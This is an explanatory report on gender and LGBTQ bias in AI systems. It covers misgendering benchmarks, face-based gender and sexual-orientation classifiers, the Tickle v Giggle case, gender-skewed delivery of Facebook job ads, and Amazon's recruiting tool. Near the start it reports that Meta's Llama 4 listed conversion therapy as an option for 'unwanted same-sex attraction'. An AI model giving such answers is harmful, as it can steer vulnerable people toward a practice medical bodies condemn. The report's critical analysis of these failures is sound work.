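| Meta's Llama 4 promoted conversion therapy | One answer and a screenshot from April 2025 | How often the model gave this answer |

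UNESCO's figures come from repeated trials, but the wording of the prompts may account for some of the negativity. The completions that GLAAD quotes begin with phrases such as "The gay person was regarded as", which are about how other people see someone. A completion could describe prejudice without endorsing it, though a gay reader may still find it demeaning. GLAAD gives no corresponding figure for straight people, so the effect of the wording can't be separated out.

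The Llama 4 claim attracted the most attention. When GLAAD asked about "unwanted same-sex attraction", the model listed conversion therapy among the approaches that "some individuals explore". Conversion therapy is any attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, and all the major American medical and mental health organisations have condemned it. Meta had recently announced that its AI would present both sides of contentious issues, and GLAAD attributes the answer to that policy.

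GLAAD doesn't report how many times it asked, or whether Llama 3 or a competitor's model answered differently. The answer shows that Llama 4 could suggest conversion therapy, but not that it usually did or that Meta's new policy was the cause. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* repeated the claim in June 2026 as a recommendation "in response to queries", which suggests it happened more often than the published evidence shows. The article included no response from Meta. Even one such answer is a serious failure, because a parent looking for help could act on it, and Meta's platform rules prohibit content that promotes conversion therapy.

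GLAAD acknowledges that much of its evidence comes from 2024-era models. It argues that outsiders cannot tell whether newer models have the same problems because companies disclose so little about their training data. This secrecy does make it hard to find the cause of a bias, but anyone with access to a new model can rerun the old prompts and compare the answers.

### Pronouns and misgendering

A 2023 test called MISGENDERED measures whether models use people's stated pronouns correctly. It gives a person's pronouns, then asks the model to fill a gap in a sentence about them. One example introduces Aamari, whose pronouns are xe/xem/xyr, and leaves out the first word of "Xe rarely showed any emotion". Words such as "xe" are neopronouns, coined as alternatives to "he", "she" and "they". In *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), Tang, Ding and colleagues repeated the test with five newer models.

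| Correct answers without worked examples | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the models in the 2023 study | 76% ("he" and "she" combined) | | 31% | 8% (all neopronouns) |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 86% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 89% | 89% | 64% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 16% | 24% | 47% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had nearly closed the gap by mid-2025, while Qwen-Turbo still did much worse with "they" and "xe" than with "he" and "she". DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably reflect trouble with the task itself, because it failed even with "he". Given a few worked examples, it got "he" right 78% of the time and "they" 99.7%.

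Tang and colleagues also reversed the task by giving the models a name and a pronoun and asking for the person's likely gender. When a woman's name appeared with a male pronoun, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" 42% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. A model that makes this error could misgender a trans man who has kept his old first name.

Test sentences that mention only one person are easier than most real text. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) tested seven open models in German, adding up to five sentences about someone else. The models chose between *er* (he), *sie* (she) and the neopronouns *xier* and *en*. When the text gave no pronoun, they almost always matched *er* and *sie* to masculine and feminine nouns, but almost never chose a neopronoun for a gender-neutral noun. They did much better with neopronouns once the text had used one for that person.

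Adding another person with different pronouns sharply reduced accuracy for all four pronoun sets, mostly because the models repeated that person's pronoun. Human readers made no mistakes on a sample of 600 items. Some misgendering is therefore a general failure to track who is who, which affects men and women too. Accuracy was still lower for neopronouns throughout. The test used older models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, but Mewes and colleagues cite 2026 research in which newer "reasoning" models barely beat chance on similar problems in English.

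People more often ask a chatbot to summarise or rewrite a text than to fill in a blank. *ProText* (Kotek and Sonnenberg, 2026) is a set of longer texts for testing whether models keep people's pronouns in such tasks. Kotek writes that users' assumption that they will "turns out to be wrong". According to *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), nearly all the models it tested tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she", and older and smaller models made the most substitutions and omissions.

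Newer models can do worse than older ones on some measures. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) found that confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct pronoun prediction in Google's Gemma 2 9B than in GPT-J-6B, an older and smaller model. *A Meta-Evaluation of Measuring LLM Misgendering* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) found that different methods of measuring misgendering can disagree with one another and with human judges, so a model that scores 99% on a fill-in-the-gap test may still misgender people in its own writing.

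### What filters remove

Developers filter web text before training a model on it. The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes every page containing a listed word, such as a slur or a sexual term. A blocklist can delete harmless pages, because queer people have reclaimed some slurs as names for themselves and pages about their health may need to mention sex. It can also leave in hostile pages that are politely worded.

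Suppose a collection has 100 pages about queer life, 60 written by queer people and 40 by hostile writers. If a filter meant only to remove offensive text deletes 30 of the 60 and 4 of the 40, the hostile share rises from 40% to about 55%. A model trained on the remaining pages would learn a larger share of its associations from people who dislike the group.

GLAAD cites a 2024 article in Nature Computational Science, which reported that AI companies' safety filters had disproportionately removed LGBTQ content. GLAAD gives no removal rates. It also quotes preliminary findings by the researcher William Agnew that mentions of queer people in training datasets tend to be more negative. Blocklists might contribute to this, but so might the amount of hostile text people post.

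Social media platforms also use models to score posts for hate or harassment, and learned associations can distort these scores. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple program that rates a film review by adding up how pleasant its words are. Their embedding linked European American names more closely with pleasant words, so replacing such a name with an African American one would lower the review's score. Similarly, if "lesbian" appeared mostly in abusive posts in the training data, a moderation model could rate "I'm a lesbian and I love this song" as toxic.

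Automated moderation can wrongly remove queer users' posts or leave abuse online, and GLAAD describes both problems. Automated systems mistake reclaimed slurs, humour and satire for hate, and hostile users exploit these systems by mass-reporting queer creators. Some people change their wording to avoid removal, a practice known as "algospeak". A platform that lowers its threshold for removing posts will catch more abuse but also delete more legitimate speech. Reducing both errors requires a better model or more human review, and GLAAD wants humans to make the final decision where harm is possible.

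The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned in a 2025 report, cited by GLAAD, that many platforms adapt the same few base models, so one model's mistake can spread to all of them. GLAAD gives no error rates for current moderation systems, but it cites a 2025 survey of LGBTQ adults in the United States by the advocacy group LGBT Tech, in which 71% worried about AI bias in moderation and 65% hoped that better moderation tools would protect them.

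### Effects on the people who see the output

Guilbeault and colleagues tested the effect of biased images on 459 Americans in November 2023. They randomly assigned some participants to search Google Images for occupations and upload one picture of each. The others searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Both groups then estimated the average age of people in the same occupations.

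Among participants who searched for occupations, those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an age estimate 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. This figure probably overstates the pictures' effect because participants chose which ones to upload. Someone who already imagined librarians as young women could have picked a matching photograph.

Comparing the two randomly assigned groups gives a much smaller number. In the group that saw no pictures of occupations, participants who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated the average age of its workers as 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly male. In the group that saw pictures, the gap between female and male pictures was 0.84 years wider. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the gap is based on the gender of the picture in one group and on participants' beliefs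 about the occupation in the other.

The main hiring result does not isolate the effect of the images either, because it comes from the group that had not seen them. That group recommended younger hires for occupations associated with women, which reflects preferences people already had. Participants also answered straight after each search, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts, and they saw search results rather than AI-generated text or images.

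The evidence on misgendering has a similar gap. Mewes and colleagues cite psychological research showing that misgendering can cause significant harm, and Tang and colleagues cite studies linking repeated misgendering to anxiety and depression. But their own experiments measured only the models' answers, not how people react when a chatbot uses the wrong pronoun for them.

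## Software that guesses a person's gender or sexuality

Software can also misgender people who never use a chatbot. Automatic gender recognition assigns a gender to a person based on their face, voice, body or name. Many commercial face-analysis services include it, and companies use it to target advertisements, recommend products and verify identities (Quaresmini and Zanotti, *Fairness through Feedback*, 2025).

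### From a face to one of two labels

The software first finds the face in an image and crops it. It then straightens and resizes the crop, evens out the lighting, and removes the neck and background. It turns the face into numbers, called features. Some programs measure distances between landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, while neural networks learn their own features from training photographs. Finally, a classifier combines the features into a score and labels the face "female" or "male" by comparing the score with a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, a face that scores 0.51 for "female" gets the same label as one that scores 0.99.

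None of these steps detects gender identity. The classifier uses whatever visual differences separated the two groups of training photographs, which can include make-up and beards as well as bone structure. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that hairstyle seems to matter even in systems designed to look only at the face.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They built a test set that was more balanced by gender and skin colour than earlier ones. According to *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023), it contained 1,270 images of parliamentarians from six countries in Europe and Africa. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in 2018, after the companies had seen the results.

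| Error rate | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, 2018 retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites the retest as evidence that public audits can prompt companies to improve. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, still had an error rate of 31.4% for darker-skinned women in 2018. But the three companies in the first audit knew which kind of photographs their software had handled poorly, so better scores on the same photographs may overstate how much it improved.

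The cause of the errors is less certain than their size. Buolamwini and Gebru compared photographs of different people, who differ in more than skin colour. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) instead used artificial faces and varied one trait at a time. It found biases linked to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not the skin-colour bias that comparisons of real photographs had suggested. If the darker-skinned women in a test set tend to have shorter hair, a classifier that treats short hair as male will misclassify them more often. These women face the same errors whatever the cause, but adding darker-skinned women with long hair to the training data won't fix the problem.

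### More recent tests

For *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues ran 6,579 photographs of cricketers through commercial services. They counted Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa as the Global North, and Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies as the Global South.

| Correct gender | Men, Global South | Women, Global North | Women, Global South |
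|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 98.8% | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Microsoft | 98.9% | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| Face++ | 99.8% | 89.7% | 61.3% |

Face++ had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 4.1% on the parliamentarians, yet its error rate for women cricketers from the Global South was almost 39%. The two groups differ, and the cricketers' photographs were small, but the result suggests that the improvement did not carry over well to new faces.

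Better training data can reduce this kind of error. Jaiswal and colleagues retrained DeepFace, a free classifier, on 16 photographs, one man and one woman from each country or region. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 89% for women from the Global South but fell from 100% to 91% for men from the same countries.

General-purpose AI models can now classify faces by gender without special training. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models on two collections of real faces. The models were right between 94% and 99% of the time, except for Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, which was right 49% of the time on one collection. On the other, three of the four models were more accurate for men, by 3 to 5 percentage points. With 120 photographs per group, gaps of that size could be partly due to chance. Elobaid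 did not break down gender accuracy by skin tone, so the study can't show whether the gap reported in *Gender Shades* has closed. Some models were much less accurate with voices. In one collection of recordings, Phi-4 classified fewer than 2% of the men as male.

Free classifiers, which anyone can build into a product, still vary widely in accuracy. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on faces made by the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. When the prompt specified only race and gender, InsightFace and DeepFace each classified 58.5% of the Black women as women, while FairFace classified at least 95.5% correctly. When the prompt specified an "unhappy" Black woman, InsightFace's accuracy fell to 1%. The people in the images aren't real, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt, so an ambiguous image could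 count as a classifier's mistake. FairFace's high accuracy when the prompt specified only race and gender suggests that most of those images did look like women.

### Transgender and non-binary people

In 2019, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues tested how accurately services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft classified gender in Instagram photographs, using hashtags such as #transwoman to establish people's gender. On average, the services correctly classified 98.3% of the women, 97.6% of the men, 87.3% of the trans women and 70.5% of the trans men, according to results reproduced by Quaresmini and Zanotti. Amazon's service had the lowest accuracy for trans men, at 61.7%. People who post selfies under such hashtags may not be typical of trans people, and the services have changed since. The newer audits by Jaiswal and by Elobaid used only male and female labels, so they don't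 show whether accuracy for trans people has improved.

The four services could not classify non-binary people correctly because they had no label for them. More photographs can't fix that, and adding a third label only partly solves the problem. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) let the model InternVL2-8B label people in AI-generated pictures as "nonbinary". The model used that label for 332 of 5,675,715 people, or about one in 17,000. Because these people weren't real, there is no correct number to compare this with. A more basic problem is that real people can look alike and have different genders, and a program that uses only their faces has to give them the same label.

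*Much Ado About Gender* (2023) summarises research in which transgender and gender non-conforming people describe being assigned a gender involuntarily as a harm in itself.

### Inferring sexual orientation from dating photographs

In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released a study in which they claimed to infer sexual orientation from faces. They collected photographs from an American dating site and worked out users' orientation from the gender of the partners they sought. The sample contained 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, half of whom were gay or lesbian. All were white, and none were bisexual.

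An existing face-recognition network turned each photograph into features, and a simple statistical model learned to tell gay users from straight ones. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model identified the gay man 81% of the time. Its accuracy for women was just over 70%. With five photographs of each person, accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges using single photographs scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

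Wang and Kosinski presented the study as a warning about privacy, but they also argued that it supported a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial shape and sexual orientation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov disputed this in 2018. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore make-up, glasses or beards. They also noted that straight men more often took selfies from below, which makes the jaw look larger, while straight women more often took them from above. A model could use these clues without detecting anything about the underlying face.

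John Leuner's 2019 replication, with new dating photographs, supports parts of both arguments. His version of the model scored 68% for men and 77% for women, and its predictions held up when the same person changed make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle. But another model, given only heavily blurred images with almost no facial detail, still scored 63% and 72%, which suggests that much of the signal comes from colour and lighting. The photographs contain information about orientation, at least when people choose them to attract a partner. Neither study shows that a passport photograph would work as well, or that the information comes from biology.

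### How many people such a tool would mislabel

The 81% figure applies to pairs in which exactly one man is gay. Using the tool on the public would be a different task, because most men are straight. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off makes both kinds of error equally common, a tool that is right for 81% of pairs would classify about 73% of individual men correctly. The five-photograph figure of 91% corresponds to about 83% of individual men.

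Suppose someone scans 100,000 men, of whom 4,000 are gay.

| Accuracy for gay men and for straight men | Gay men flagged | Straight men flagged | Share of flagged men who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% (one photograph) | 2,920 | 25,920 | 10% |
| 83% (five photographs) | 3,320 | 16,320 | 17% |
| 99% (imaginary tool) | 3,960 | 960 | 80% |

The last column comes from dividing the gay men flagged by everyone flagged:

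2,920 / (2,920 + 25,920) = 0.10

Nine in ten men whom the one-photograph tool labels gay would be straight. A stricter cut-off would flag fewer straight men but miss more gay men. Wang and Kosinski tested a stricter cut-off on 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using at least five photographs of each. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay.

A tool this unreliable can still be dangerous. Police in a country that criminalises homosexuality might use it to decide whom to investigate, and every man it flagged would be at risk, whether he was gay or not.

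### Body scanners and driver checks

Security officers at American airports used to guess each traveller's gender by sight and press a button for male or female. The scanner's software then compared the traveller's body with the body expected for that sex. A trans woman could set off an alarm at the groin if the officer chose "female", or at the chest if the officer chose "male", and then face a pat-down. In 2022 the Transportation Security Administration announced new software that can detect hidden objects without the officer choosing a gender.

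Driver identity checks use face verification, which compares two photographs and doesn't produce a gender label. These checks can still fail people whose faces change during transition. CNBC reported in 2018 that Uber's selfie check had locked transgender drivers out of their accounts. Elobaid tested face verification and found smaller gaps between women and men than between ethnic groups. Gemini was right for 80% of the Asian women and 94.5% of the Black women. The study did not test photographs taken before and after transition.

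### Tickle v Giggle

Giggle was an Australian women-only social media app that Sall Grover founded in 2020. New users had to upload a selfie, and another company's AI software checked whether the face was a woman's. In 2021, Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman whose birth certificate records her as female, gained access after the software classified her as a woman. Months later, a person reviewed her selfie and overruled the software, and Giggle revoked her access, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Not a giggling matter*.

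Tickle sued. In August 2024 a judge found that Giggle and Grover had discriminated indirectly, by imposing a condition that disadvantaged transgender women, and awarded her A$10,000. Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026, three judges found that Giggle and Grover had directly discriminated against Tickle twice, first by excluding her and then by refusing to readmit her. They held that Giggle and Grover had acted on her gender-related appearance in the selfie, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026). They raised the damages to A$20,000, partly because of Grover's conduct.

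Grover argued that sex is "binary and immutable" and that the app addressed disadvantages women face online, according to The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover’s appeal in transgender discrimination case*. She claimed the app was a "special measure", which Australian law allows to achieve equality between men and women. The judges said this would not be a defence to a claim of gender identity discrimination, so they did not have to decide whether the app was a special measure.

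The High Court refused to hear a further appeal on 10 September 2026, saying there was "no reason to doubt" that interpretation. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), a legal blog post, argues instead that Parliament meant special measures to be a defence against every kind of discrimination claim. It notes that the appeal judges acknowledged theirs was not the most natural reading of the text. It adds that the refusal sets no precedent, although the May ruling binds lower federal courts. The High Court could still consider what "sex" means in the Act in another case. Equality Australia's *Giggle v Tickle* (2026), from a group that supported Tickle, calls the May judgment the leading Australian authority on gender identity discrimination.

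The case did not decide whether a company may use automatic gender recognition to control entry to a service. Such software can also exclude women from women-only apps. At the error rate Jaiswal and colleagues measured, an app that relied on Face++ would turn away 39 of every 100 women like the cricketers from the Global South.

### Ban it or limit it?

Campaigners who want a ban argue that a face doesn't reveal gender or sexuality, that errors mostly affect people who already face discrimination, and that anyone who needs to know someone's gender can ask. Guessing sexual orientation also risks outing people. Google removed gender labels from its image-recognition service in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender classification from its face service. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that infer a person's sexual orientation from biometric data such as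 faces, but the prohibition doesn't mention gender.

Quaresmini and Zanotti doubt that a complete ban on gender recognition is feasible. They would allow it only where the result doesn't decide who gets a service or benefit, which would rule out Giggle's entry check. They would also show users the guess and give them five seconds to change it to "man", "woman" or "non-binary". If the user does nothing, the guess stands, so someone who looks away for a moment stays misgendered if the guess was wrong. Quaresmini and Zanotti also raise the objection that a site could just ask users their gender. Asking is simpler and more accurate when the user is present and able to answer.

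Researchers who want to know how often an image generator draws women as engineers can't ask the people in its pictures their gender. Those people have no gender identity to get wrong, and what matters is how viewers would see them. Human judges can label thousands of faces, but *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* covered more than five million.

An inaccurate gender classifier can distort a study of bias in an image generator. Suppose a generator produces pictures of 50 Black women and 50 Black men, and researchers use DeepFace to label them. If DeepFace is as accurate as Doh and colleagues found, 58.5% for Black women and about 100% for men, it would count about 29 women and 71 men. The researchers would then report a strong bias towards men that the generator doesn't have. To catch the error, they would need people to label a sample of the same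 pictures, with enough Black women in it to measure the classifier's accuracy for them separately.

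## Who is shown a job advertisement

Facebook users usually state their gender in their profiles, and the platform can use that, along with much other data it records about them, to decide who sees a job advertisement. Even if an employer asks to reach every adult in a region, the audience may be 90% male.

### How the platform chooses

The employer supplies the text, picture and link, describes who may see the ad, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as "reach" (showing the ad to as many people as possible) or "conversion" (getting as many people as possible to act on it, for example by applying). Employers could once exclude women when describing who may see the ad, but Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop advertisers targeting job, housing and credit ads by gender, according to Ali, Korolova and colleagues' *Discrimination through optimization* (2019).

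The platform then delivers the ad. Whenever it has space to show a user an ad, it runs an auction among all the ads aimed at that person, and the one with the highest total value appears. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

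The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta's software bid for them, so Meta's models produce all three quantities, and the employer sees none of them.

Gender can affect the estimated action rate, because a model trained on past clicks may predict that men are more likely to click on a mechanic's job. It can also affect the price. If other advertisers pay more for women's attention, a job advertisement with a modest bid will lose more of the auctions for women, even when women are just as likely as men to click.

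Take an invented garage that bids €2 per click, and leave out the quality score. It has 1,000 chances to show its ad to men and 1,000 to women, each a different person. If everyone has a 2% chance of clicking, the ad is worth 4 cents in each auction. The best rival ad is worth between 3 and 5 cents, with every value in that range equally likely, so the garage wins half the time. When the predicted click rate for men is 2.1%, the ad is worth 4.2 cents for a man, and the garage's share of those auctions is:

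(4.2 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.6

| | Ad's value in cents (men, women) | Best rival's value in cents (men, women) | Auctions won (men, women) | Men's share of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 4.0, 4.0 | 3–5, 3–5 | 500, 500 | 50% |
| Predicted click rate of 2.1% for men and 1.9% for women | 4.2, 3.8 | 3–5, 3–5 | 600, 400 | 60% |
| Women's attention costs more | 4.0, 4.0 | 3–5, 3.5–5.5 | 500, 250 | 67% |
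| Women's attention costs more, but the garage bids €2.40 | 4.8, 4.8 | 3–5, 3.5–5.5 | 900, 650 | 58% |
| Both the click-rate gap and the price gap, with a €2 bid | 4.2, 3.8 | 3–5, 3.5–5.5 | 600, 150 | 80% |

With a gap of 0.2 percentage points in the predicted click rate, three men see the garage's ad for every two women. The auction exaggerates small differences because an ad worth even slightly less than its rival doesn't appear at all. Adding a modest difference in price makes the audience 80% male.

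### Price, pictures and predictions

A 2015 study by Amit Datta and colleagues found that Google accounts marked as female saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs, but the study could not identify the cause. In 2019 Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published a field test of ads for careers in science and technology. They aimed the ads at both sexes, but more men than women saw them. Women who saw the ads were more likely to click, so lack of interest did not explain the gap well. According to Ali and colleagues, Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that the gap arose because showing ads to women cost more.

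Ali and colleagues tested how budget affects who sees an ad by running identical Facebook ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. An employer with a small budget can therefore reach fewer women than men, even without prejudice on its part or any prediction about who wants the job.

The researchers then kept the budget and target audience constant and changed the ad. The picture affected the share of men and women shown the ad far more than the words did. To find out whether Facebook was reacting to users' clicks or classifying the picture, they made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they aimed these ads at all American adults, the people shown the masculine pictures were about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the feminine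 ones. Users could not tell the squares apart, so the difference almost certainly came from software that had classified the hidden pictures.

Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of job with five pictures each, asking Facebook to maximise clicks. The most extreme results were for lumber jobs, whose ads reached an audience that was 90% male, and supermarket cashier jobs, whose ads reached one that was 85% female. All the ads ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so competition from other advertisers can't explain the difference between jobs. The researchers caution that other lumber ads might reach a different mix of men and women.

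### Separating gender from qualifications

Facebook could still have argued that more men than women were qualified for lumber work, and American law allows employers to prefer people with the qualifications a job really requires. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for qualifications by advertising similar jobs at employers whose workforces differed in gender balance.

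| Job | Employer expected to attract more men | Employer expected to attract more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of such jobs at jewellers) |

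Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is about equally qualified to deliver groceries, so a platform that considered only qualifications would show both ads to similar audiences. In February 2021 the researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. They used the conversion objective and targeted roughly equal numbers of male and female voters in North Carolina. In all nine comparisons on Facebook, the two audiences differed significantly by gender, and the ad for the job with the higher share of men in its workforce reached a higher share of men.

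On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant difference, and the ninth barely crossed the threshold for significance. These results are limited evidence of fairness. LinkedIn didn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from the viewers' counties, and in one set of runs they could not infer it for 31% to 44% of the times the ads appeared. In that set, women made up 49% of the identifiable audience for the Domino's ad and 54% for the Instacart ad. With about 450 identifiable views per ad, chance could produce such a gap, but the test could also miss a real gap of that size.

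The employer's choice of objective explains part of Facebook's result. When the researchers switched to "reach", which asks only for the largest possible audience, the gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a significant difference. It is harder for Meta to blame the advertiser for these remaining gaps, because an employer that chooses "reach" has not asked Facebook to look for likely applicants.

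### Meta's correction system

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads. It agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System", which compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it and adjusts the bids to bring the two closer. For gender, the system measures:

variance = ½ × (|men's eligible share − men's actual share| + |women's eligible share − women's actual share|)

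The eligible share is a group's portion of all the ads that people in the target audience saw over the previous 30 days. If women's eligible share is 50% but they receive 40% of an ad's views, the gap is 10 percentage points for both women and men, and the variance is half the sum of the two gaps, or 10%. Meta must keep the gender variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. It also chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no target.

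The formula counts views rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would therefore count as perfect equality.

A 2025 audit, the first independent test of Meta's variance reduction system on real ads, ran the same ads with and without the system. The system reduced variance, but gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases. Across all the tests, including those for race, ads under the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. For one hair product ad, views often fell in both groups being compared, so the audience became more equal partly because fewer people saw the ad. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

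To compare Meta's categories, the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a housing, credit or employment ad and measured the race of its audience. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience without the system, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the other two labels. Meta's voluntary correction for credit and employment ads therefore looks weaker than the one the settlement requires for housing ads. None of this directly shows whether job ads now reach women, and someone would have to repeat the test with real vacancies to find out whether the correction is also weaker for gender.

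### The Dutch and French decisions

The complaints that reached European equality bodies relied on ads for real vacancies. Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, first placed ads on Facebook in the UK without selecting viewers by gender. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% for pilots, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. The group then ran similar tests in other countries, including France and the Netherlands, in 2022 and 2023. Across those countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs and women 78.6% for stereotypically female ones, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

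Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. Unlike the 2021 audit, the tests had not matched jobs by qualifications, but the Institute found them strong enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta did not rebut. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, reports that the Institute also found that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes users and to take steps to counteract this.

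Meta accepted that its algorithm can use gender as an input, but argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness had reported that some ads went mostly to certain age groups. These details come from an interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, and the accompanying report in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, published by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026.

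On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des Droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender. It gave Meta three months to correct this. Meta rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

In a statement quoted by MediaLaws, Meta said that it does not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. This does not address the complaints, which were about what Meta's own software does after the advertiser has chosen an audience. Meta's American system shows that the company can measure and adjust delivery by gender when it has to. The French deadline passed in January 2026, but when Anadolu Ajansı covered the cases nine months later, it reported no change to the algorithm and no further legal step in either country.

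### Do the ads follow people's interests?

Platforms defend this kind of delivery by saying that advertisers want to reach people who are likely to click. If more men than women want to be mechanics, a garage with €100 to spend will probably get more applications by showing its ad mostly to men, and fewer people will see an ad they don't care about. Ali and colleagues see little legal problem with showing cosmetics ads mostly to women, but they consider jobs and housing different because the law protects equal access to them.

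Some of the skew is unrelated to interest. The budget experiment changed the share of men in the audience without changing the ad, and in Lambrecht and Tucker's test women were more interested than men. Even when interest does differ, the difference can be too small to justify the result. In the garage example with both gaps, women are 47.5% of the people who would click if everyone saw the ad, but only 20% of those who see it.

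The paired employers are a harder case because Imana and colleagues' 2021 design controls for qualifications but not for job preferences. Women may well prefer selling jewellery to selling cars. Preference is a less plausible explanation for the software engineering jobs at Netflix and Nvidia, where the audiences also differed. Platforms could settle the question by showing a sample of vacancies to randomly chosen women and men and publishing how many of each applied. Ali and colleagues suggest random delivery as one possible remedy for such ads.

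A prediction that is accurate for women in general is still wrong for some of them. A woman who wants to work in a lumber yard can pick up a trade magazine aimed at men and read its job ads. On Facebook, she has no practical way to find out which job ads the software hasn't shown her, or to correct the prediction that she isn't interested. She may still find the job elsewhere. The audits measured only who saw the ads, not who applied or was hired.

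These studies also provide almost no information about queer people. Facebook's reports to advertisers list gender as "female", "male" or "uncategorized", and Ali and colleagues excluded the uncategorized users, who made up at most 1% of their audiences. They could not tell whether this group included users who had entered a custom gender.

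## How AI systems screen job applicants

In 2014 Amazon set up a team to build software that would rate job applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the software treated women and men differently for technical jobs. Dastin (2018) reported this in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people who knew the project. The case is still the standard example of biased AI hiring.

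An Amazon team built 500 models for different jobs and locations. It trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men, and taught each model to recognise about 50,000 terms. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected the models for those terms but could not rule out that they would use other proxies for gender. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

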